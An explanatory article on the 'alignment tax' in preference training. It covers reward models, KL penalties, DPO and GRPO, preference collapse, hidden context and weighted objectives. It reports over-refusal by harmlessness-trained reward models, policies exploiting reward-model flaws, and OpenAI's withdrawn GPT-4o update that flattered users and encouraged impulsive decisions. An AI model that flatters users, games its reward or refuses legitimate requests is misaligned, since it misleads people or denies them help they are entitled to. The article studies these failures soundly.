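# The alignment tax: how training on a single reward score can crowd out harmlessness, conciseness and other objectives

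## What "alignment tax" means and how preference training works

Developers usually want a language model to give answers that help the person asking, do no harm, cover what matters and stay short. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a huge body of text, does not reliably produce such answers, so developers then train the model on human judgements of good and bad responses. In this further training, each response usually gets a single score. When the score goes up, some of the qualities it is meant to reflect may improve while others stall or get worse, a loss sometimes called the "alignment tax".

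Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day, and at what dose it becomes dangerous. Most people who ask this have a headache or are looking after someone who does, and a reply with both figures serves them best. A few are thinking of hurting themselves, and telling them the dangerous dose is risky. A refusal may protect those few, but it leaves everyone else guessing at a dose, which is also dangerous. Completeness also conflicts with conciseness, because a complete answer would cover alcohol, liver disease and other medicines, while a person with a headache probably wants two lines.

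In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned system as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful model should make a clear attempt to answer the question, and do so concisely. A harmless one should also notice when its advice is sensitive or consequential and take care. They expected these criteria to conflict, and accepted that the best behaviour would be a compromise between them. An *objective* is any quality that developers want training to improve, such as harmlessness or conciseness.

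### Three uses of the term

In its oldest use, "alignment tax" means the extra time and resources a project needs to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest ways of working. A page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, lets readers vote on a more specific proposition. It states that a project careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a project that has the same ideas and similar computing resources but cuts every corner.

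The word "tax" seems to have come later. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and adds that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page counts money, developer time, computing power and lost performance as parts of the tax. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the point where alignment destroys all the system's usefulness. Christiano saw two ways to cope with it: companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

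Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and delay before deployment. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, guessed that InstructGPT, the company's early instruction-following model, had cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work took about nine months the first time, and Leike thought a team that already had the tools could do it in three. Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its score before alignment, the tax is 100%.

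Machine-learning papers mostly use "alignment tax" to mean a fall in general abilities, such as benchmark scores, after alignment training. *Capability loss* is a clearer name for this. Askell and colleagues tested for it without retraining the models. They put a prompt of fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long, before each test question and compared the scores with and without it. On two programming tests, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. Three months later, the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied the term to falls on reading and translation benchmarks after training on human preferences.

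A more recent use of the term concerns trade-offs between desired qualities. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers construct preference data, describes the alignment tax as what happens when a unified reward "favors easily optimizable sub-objectives over others". Its examples are helpfulness against harmlessness and, from 2025 work on summarisation by Song and colleagues, completeness against conciseness. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "alignment tax" means a loss in one desired quality while training improves another.

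One of Song's citations does not support that definition. The survey credits it to the 2024 version of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), but that paper is about forgetting. Lin and colleagues took a model that could already follow instructions, trained it further on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and defined the tax as the resulting loss of capability in question answering, reading comprehension and translation. This comparison cannot show whether helpfulness rose at the expense of harmlessness. Song's claim may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

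The uses of the term overlap in some cases, such as over-refusal, where a model declines or dodges a request it could have answered safely. Leike counts refusing legitimate requests as a possible performance tax, but one could equally call it a loss of helpfulness in exchange for harmlessness.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to cover capability loss and conflict between objectives with a single equation. The paper treats each quality as a direction in the space of a model's internal activations, and training as a step of limited length $B$ through that space. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ available at a given capability change $\Delta_C$ is

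$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

At a right angle, the model can take the full safety gain without losing capability. Beyond a right angle, a step straight towards safety reduces capability. Young derives an equation of the same form for two objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness, with capability held fixed. The argument is geometric and includes no new measurements. It assumes that qualities correspond to straight directions inside a model, and Young does not claim earlier experiments as evidence for it. Young's description of a zero angle as an unavoidable trade-off is misleading, because at that angle the equation gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, which means that the two qualities rise together.

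### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method of preference training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still describes as dominant for alignment. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, for example, about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers, which gave the researchers a starting model.

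A labeller then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison judges the whole response, so someone has to decide what "better" means when the objectives conflict. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but in their final evaluations they asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what they really cared about.

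To turn pairs into numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}.$$

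If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, and Askell and colleagues used their preference formula to fit chess-style ratings to their own models. On that scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

A *reward model* supplies the scores. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its last layer, which normally picks the next word, and trained it to read a prompt and a response and output one number, a *scalar reward*. Training minimises the average of

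$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred. The loss is large when the reward model puts the rejected response ahead and small when it puts the preferred one well ahead. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the human-written answers an average score of 0.

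The scores are noisy. Labellers in the project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the preferences of labellers they had not trained on about 70% of the time. A reward model is therefore nearly as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller is, but it is still wrong about 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula also puts all responses on a single scale. If half the labellers prefer the full painkiller answer because it is more useful and half prefer the guarded one because it is safer, the two responses get equal scores, just as they would if no labeller had a preference.

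### Training the model on the reward

The last step trains the language model itself. Researchers call this model the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small.

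Left to chase the score alone, the policy would sooner or later find text that the reward model wrongly rates highly. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn of incoherent gibberish that exploits such flaws. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The full goal is to maximise the average of

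$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets the price. If the policy has made a response twice as likely as it was at the start, that response loses $0.69\beta$ points.

This problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra find it. For a single prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying the starting probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then dividing by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

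$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for $r$ turns the goal into $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

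Suppose, with invented numbers, that the painkiller question has only two possible replies. The starting model gives the full answer 20% of the time and a guarded one 80% of the time, and the reward model scores the full answer one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the full answer about 40% of the time. The share rises to 65% with $\beta=0.5$ and to above 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$, so a modest lead in the score becomes near-certainty when the penalty is weak. Which objective the extra point came from makes no difference, because the reward enters the solution only as a total. Real training only approximates $\pi^*$, since it uses a limited number of sampled responses and training steps.

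*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same solution to skip the reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put this into Bradley-Terry and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of chosen and rejected responses:

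$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO trains the policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one by more than the starting model did. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that it can match or beat PPO on summarisation and sentiment control, with a much simpler setup. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but each pair still records only which response is better overall.

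*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from Shao and colleagues in 2024, keeps the explicit score but compares it with a different baseline. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score instead. If four responses score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the average is 3, so GRPO makes the last response more likely and the first less likely, and doesn't push the middle two either way. GRPO needs less compute, but Song's survey notes a later finding that the way it normalises scores within the group can conflate the quality of a model's reasoning with the length of its response, which is worrying for anyone who cares about conciseness.

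### Weights, minority objectives and the Pareto front

*Scalarisation* means combining scores on several objectives into one number, usually with a weighted sum. Suppose the full painkiller answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, while an answer with the daily limit, an overdose warning and a helpline number scores 7 on both. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the full answer wins 7.5 to 7. With equal weights and the same scores, it loses 6.5 to 7.

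A *minority objective* is one with little influence on the reward. The obvious cause is a low weight. If completeness has a weight of 0.95 and conciseness 0.05, a summary can double in length and lose very little reward. An objective can also have little influence because it improves slowly or because the data rarely test it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to flag several kinds of problem, including violent content and harmful advice, but most flags were too rare on their customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference between models. An objective that so few prompts test has little chance to affect the score, even if the developers value it highly.

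The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose the painkiller example had two more replies: a flat refusal, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, and a vague reply without the overdose warning, scoring 5 and 6. The full answer, the answer with a warning and the refusal are all on the front, since moving between them improves one objective and worsens the other. The vague reply is not on the front, because the answer with a warning scores higher on both. A model that drifts from the full answer to the vague reply becomes more harmless and less helpful, but only part of the lost helpfulness is due to a real conflict between the objectives. The answer with a warning would have given more harmlessness for a smaller loss of helpfulness.

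## How several qualities become one score

The painkiller example used explicit weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Standard RLHF has no explicit weights, so the balance between the objectives results from decisions that developers often make for other reasons.

### Weights that nobody writes down

One of those decisions is which prompts to use. Every comparison counts equally in the reward model's training. Suppose a developer collects 9,000 comparisons on recipes, code and summaries, and 1,000 on dangerous requests. A reward model that gets every dangerous request wrong can still get 90% of the comparisons right. The developer may think harmlessness deserves far more than a 10% weight, but the split reflects what customers happened to ask.

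The reward model can learn from a comparison only about qualities on which the two responses differ. Song points out that even a human expert can't assign a meaningful preference margin to responses that are all alike. Likewise, if every candidate summary is about 200 words long, the annotators' choices carry no information about conciseness.

The score also depends on what annotators notice. Suppose one summary leaves out a fact and the other is padded. If most annotators spot the missing fact and few mind the padding, the padded summary wins the vote, even if all of them would say they like short summaries. Automated judges, which often stand in for human annotators, also tend to favour longer responses.

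The Bradley-Terry model adds its own weighting by converting the share $p$ of annotators who prefer one response into a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The gap is 2.9 when 95% of annotators agree on which of two answers is safer, but only 0.4 when 60% agree on which is more helpful. It measures how reliably people agree, which can be very different from how much the difference matters. A spelling mistake that everyone sees can therefore lower a response's reward more than a wrong dose that only a pharmacist would catch.

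### Weights that somebody does write down

The alternative is an explicit weighted sum of the scores $r_i$ on the separate objectives:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

The weights $w_i$ are now explicit, so colleagues can debate them and a developer can change them without collecting new comparisons. However, their effect depends on the scale of each score. With equal weights, the full painkiller answer (9 for helpfulness, 4 for harmlessness) scored 6.5 and lost to the answer with a warning (7 on both), which scored 7. If harmlessness had been scored from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the same two answers would have scored 4.7 and 3.85. The full answer would have won because harmlessness would have had a tenth of its former influence, even with equal weights.

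Training uses differences in score between responses, so an objective's influence depends roughly on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Even an objective with a weight of 0.5 has no influence on a prompt where every response gets the same score for it. Developers can address this imbalance between objectives by rescaling each score before adding them up. Normalising only the total, as the usual form of GRPO does, leaves the imbalance in place.

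When separate reward models are trained on comparisons, the gaps between their scores still depend on how often annotators agree. If annotators agree 95% of the time about harmlessness and 60% of the time about helpfulness, the typical gap in harmlessness scores will be about seven times as large as the gap in helpfulness scores. A developer who weights the two models equally therefore makes harmlessness the main objective without meaning to.

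### How a 70% majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the fuller of two answers, and the other 30% prefer the shorter one because it is easier to read. The reward gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points in favour of the fuller answer. Putting it into the exact solution for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{fuller})}{\pi^*(\text{shorter})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{fuller})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{shorter})}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

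If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 1, the policy gives the fuller answer 70% of the time, as often as the annotators would choose it. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula raises those 7-to-3 odds to the tenth power, which makes them about 4,800 to 1. The policy then gives the fuller answer more than 99.9% of the time, even though 30% of the votes went to the other answer for its conciseness.

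The starting model matters too, as these results from the formula show:

| Fuller answer at the start | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | >99.9% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 98% |

With a strong penalty, a habit of the starting model can outweigh the annotators.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it *preference collapse* when, in the extreme case, the model almost entirely ignores the minority's preference. They show that without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the best policy to ignore the other 49% completely. With the penalty, the policy matches the reward model's proportions only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives every response the same probability. The bias remains even if the reward model is perfect, so collecting better comparisons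 would not remove it.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how the starting model contributes to the problem. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and compared how likely the starting model was to write each one. With both of the open models they used, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one response was often overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that this is partly due to length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks as the text gets longer. The result is limited evidence about objectives because it compares two exact texts, and a model that almost never writes one particular short answer may still write many others.

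To address this, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's proportions exactly. The plain version sometimes produced gibberish, so they applied the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. Their measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. In one set of runs, though, the average response nearly doubled in length, which would be worse for anyone who wanted concise answers.

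They also qualify their point about small values of $\beta$. Real reward models often overfit their training data, so the gap they learn may be wrong, and $\beta$ can then help correct its scale. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore does not prove collapse.

A policy should not necessarily match the annotators' proportions. If 30% of annotators approve a dangerous answer because they missed the danger, the policy should never give that answer. Matching makes more sense when the 30% have noticed a real problem, such as needless length. The reward model can't distinguish these cases because it learns only from the 70/30 split, which is the same in both.

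### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, a lapse of attention, or the objective the annotator had in mind. The paper's main example is HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When developers pool the pairs to train one reward model, the instruction behind each judgement becomes hidden context.

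The paper proves that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating each alternative. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

The painkiller replies show what this means for two objectives. Suppose annotators compare the full answer, the answer with a warning, and the refusal without making mistakes, and a share $q$ of the comparisons are about helpfulness while the rest are about harmlessness. The full answer wins every helpfulness comparison and loses every harmlessness comparison, so its Borda count is $q$. The refusal's is $1-q$. The answer with a warning beats the refusal on helpfulness and the full answer on harmlessness, so its count is the average of $q$ and $1-q$, which is always 0.5. If 60%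 of the comparisons are about helpfulness, the full answer gets the highest reward. If 40% are, the refusal does. The answer with a warning can at best tie for first place, when $q$ is exactly one half. The share $q$ therefore acts as a weight, although the developer may think of it as a fact about the dataset.

The vague reply is worse than the answer with a warning on both objectives, so adding it to the comparisons raises the Borda count of the answer with a warning to two thirds. The counts of the full answer and the refusal stay at $q$ and $1-q$. The answer with a warning now gets the highest reward whenever $q$ is between one third and two thirds, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

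In a real dataset, a single prompt rarely gets both kinds of judgement. The reward model has to generalise from similar prompts, so the relevant share is the one among those prompts. Developers seldom know what it is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model will usually still rank responses by their average value to annotators if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Competing objectives break that condition, because a dangerous answer gains on one objective what it loses on the other.

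To see the effect in practice, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model gave the harmful response the higher score 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 72.6% of the time, the harmlessness model 49.5% and the combined model 68.2%. The combined model was about 4 points less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model, and it favored the harmful response to jailbreaks about 21 points more often than the harmlessness model. The harmlessness model isn't a usable alternative, since it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

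Their method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The range widens where annotators seem to have applied different standards. The text alone could explain 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% in the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. Judging each response by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. Training a separate model for each objective would be more direct, but it requires a record of which objective each annotator was judging, which many datasets lack.

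### What reward models learn from mixed data

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, ran a larger version of the same comparison. They used six small language models, three from the SmolLM2 family and three from GPT-2. They trained each one on HH-RLHF for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for both, and repeated every run three times, which gave 54 reward models. They tested these on three public benchmarks by checking how often each model gave the best response the highest score. Some of the results, in percent, with averages calculated from their task scores:

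| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| Answering requests that deserve an answer (XSTest) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tasks | 51 | 44 | 50 |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tasks | 31 | 71 | 61 |

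Training on both objectives lowered scores by about one point on the helpfulness tasks and ten on the harmlessness tasks. The mixed models lost more than half of the accuracy on dangerous requests. However, the harmlessness-only models almost always preferred a refusal, even when an answer was appropriate, and mixing in helpfulness data corrected much of that. Part of the ten-point loss came from fixing this over-refusal.

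Tanwar and Atanasova put more emphasis on *retention*. They count the test cases that at least one of the two specialists gets right, and measure what share of these the mixed model also gets right. The share was 0.57 for helpfulness tasks and 0.62 for harmlessness tasks. Retention is a very strict measure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a heavy loss. If one specialist always prefers to answer and the other always prefers to refuse, one of them will be right every time, which no single model could match. Comparing the mixed model with each specialist separately is fairer.

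They also found that even when a mixed model ranked two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's. With a smaller gap between the two scores, training changes the policy less. In the formula for the best policy, halving the gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

For each objective, they also identified the 10% of neurons (the network's basic computing units) that were most active on that objective's data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about a point or less. In another test, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model.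 On harmlessness tasks, the two specialists tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions, with an agreement score of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. On helpfulness tasks the score was −0.04, which indicates almost no conflict. The evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons is therefore much stronger for harmlessness than for helpfulness, and it comes only from small models, where capacity is scarce.

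Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tried to recover the implicit weights. They compared two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on HH-RLHF and one from after. Both versions had also been trained on other preference data. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each response in the dataset's 160,800 pairs had each of 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward, with the prompt and the other features held constant.

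Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The amount eloquence added to a response's score fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. The training had clearly worked, but eloquence, which the dataset was never meant to teach, still raised the score nearly 40% as much as harmlessness did.

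The trained reward model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, down from 43% before training. Some of the remaining disagreements probably arose because the human labels were mistaken or reflected a standard that neither version of the model had learned. Where both versions disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with it only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions agreed with it.

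GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of the pairs. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the labels were yes-or-no, so two helpful answers got the same label even if one was more helpful. Still, the annotators had to choose, and style can influence the choice more when two responses are nearly equal on the intended objectives. Revel and colleagues tested this by having another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the rewrites that left the helpfulness and harmlessness labels unchanged, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. If the preferred response had become less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the other response rose by 13%. Revel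 and colleagues caution that other language models would have assigned some of the labels differently.

### Minority objectives and minorities of people

Everybody may value a minority objective. For example, all annotators might slightly prefer short answers but still vote for a longer one whenever it contains an extra fact. A minority of people, by contrast, is a group whose preferences differ from those of most annotators, possibly on an objective that dominates the reward.

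Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company builds a chatbot to help school students apply to college and trains it on customers' votes about which answers are helpful. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Even though helpfulness is the only objective, the chatbot learns to leave out information that poorer students badly need.

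For example, suppose 80% of customers are well off and lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 points per customer. But each customer casts one vote, so the vote is four to one against mentioning it, and the reward is 1.4 points higher for leaving it out. If the policy started out equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out, training with $\beta=0.1$ would make it mention the grant about once in a million replies. This happens because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because a small group with extreme views would gain influence.

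Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that pooling people's comparisons avoids the question of how much each person's preferences should count. They propose estimating each person's preferences separately and combining them with explicit weights. Their analysis defines a person's benefit as the value that person gets from the model compared with a random choice between two responses. They show that scaling up a model's preferences, so that it chooses more decisively, helps people who on balance agree with it and harms those who on balance disagree.

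Lowering $\beta$ does the same thing when the starting odds are equal. In the 70/30 example, suppose everyone values their preferred answer 1 point above the other. With $\beta=1$, each member of the majority gains 0.2 points compared with a coin toss, and each member of the minority loses 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the gain and the loss are both close to 0.5. The total for 100 people rises from 8 points to 20, so near-certainty is best overall when everyone cares equally, although the minority is worse off. If the minority cares more than 7/3 times as much as the majority, lowering $\beta$ makes the total worse too.

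When a group of people depends on a quality that seldom wins votes, the same arithmetic harms both that objective and the group. People who use screen readers, for example, may need short answers far more than other users do. If few of the annotators use screen readers and the penalty on length is weak, the model stops giving short answers, which hurts these users most. A larger weight on conciseness would help them, but it wouldn't help the students who need the Pell Grant, because their problem is whose idea of helpfulness the data contain.

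### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

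OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

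Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest, even if nobody decides that the old signal matters less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If user feedback gets 40% of the total weight, the two replies tie. Above 40%, the flattering reply wins, even though the primary signal still scores the frank reply 1 point higher.

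OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But a trial that relies on users' approval is likely to have the same bias as a reward based on that approval, and none of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

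In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives the weights or reports a training run without the new signal. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and named several changes that may have contributed. The case is good evidence that a developer can accidentally upset the balance between explicit reward signals, but it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data.

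## Which compromises a weighted sum can and cannot select

Changing the weights and retraining can fix a model that is too flattering or too evasive only if some set of weights leads to the behaviour the developer wants. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, argued that scalarisation has "fundamental limitations" as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies. A stronger claim is that a single score cannot represent some trade-offs at all. Whether either claim is true depends on whether the policy may choose at random, and on whether the developer cares about average scores or about each answer.

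### A compromise that no weights select

Three policies might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. The (4, 4) policy is on the Pareto front, because switching to either of the others gains on one objective and loses on the other. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the three totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. The (4, 4) policy would have the highest total only if $w$ were both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so no choice of weights selects it. A developer who regards a zero on either objective as a failure would still choose it.

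A weighted sum can select some balanced options. In the painkiller example, the answer with a warning (7 for helpfulness, 7 for harmlessness) has a higher total than both the full answer (9 and 4) and the refusal (2 and 9) whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.29 and 0.6. If it had scored 6 on both, it would still have been on the Pareto front, but no weights would have selected it. On a graph with one objective on each axis, the point (7, 7) lies above the straight line that joins the other two answers, while (6, 6) lies just below it, in a dent in the front. Weighted sums cannot select points in these dents, called *concave* regions.

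*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) illustrates the same failure with a bandit problem, a one-step choice between options. If the policy must always pick the same option, weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-optimal ones.

### What changes when policies can mix

Now suppose a policy can choose at random, acting like the (10, 0) policy half the time and the (0, 10) policy the other half. Its average score is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Once such mixtures are available, the (4, 4) policy is no longer efficient on average, so a developer who cares only about averages loses nothing when the weighted sum does not select it.

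The argument works for any two policies. If their average scores are $v_1$ and $v_2$, a policy that follows the first with probability $p$ and otherwise follows the second averages

$$p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_2,$$

which is a point on the straight line between them. Varying $p$ reaches every point on that line. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is *convex*, and it has no dents. At any efficient point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights, since no achievable average has a higher weighted total than the point it touches. At (5, 5) the touching line runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the weights are equal.

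For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, convexity follows almost immediately because a mixture of two probability distributions over replies is also a probability distribution over replies. Convexity is harder to prove for an agent that takes many steps, because choosing between two policies with one coin toss at the start differs from tossing a new coin at every step. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set of achievable averages is convex even for policies whose choice probabilities depend only on the current state. Every efficient average is therefore optimal under some set of nonnegative weights. Their analysis assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that future rewards count for less than immediate ones.

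According to Lu and colleagues, researchers had believed for more than a decade that these averages formed irregular shapes, and they cite a 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues as an example. They add that convexity follows from older work on decision problems with constraints. Conversely, strictly positive weights always lead to an efficient policy. A weight of zero may not, because if the second objective has zero weight, a policy that scores (10, 0) ties with one that scores (10, 3).

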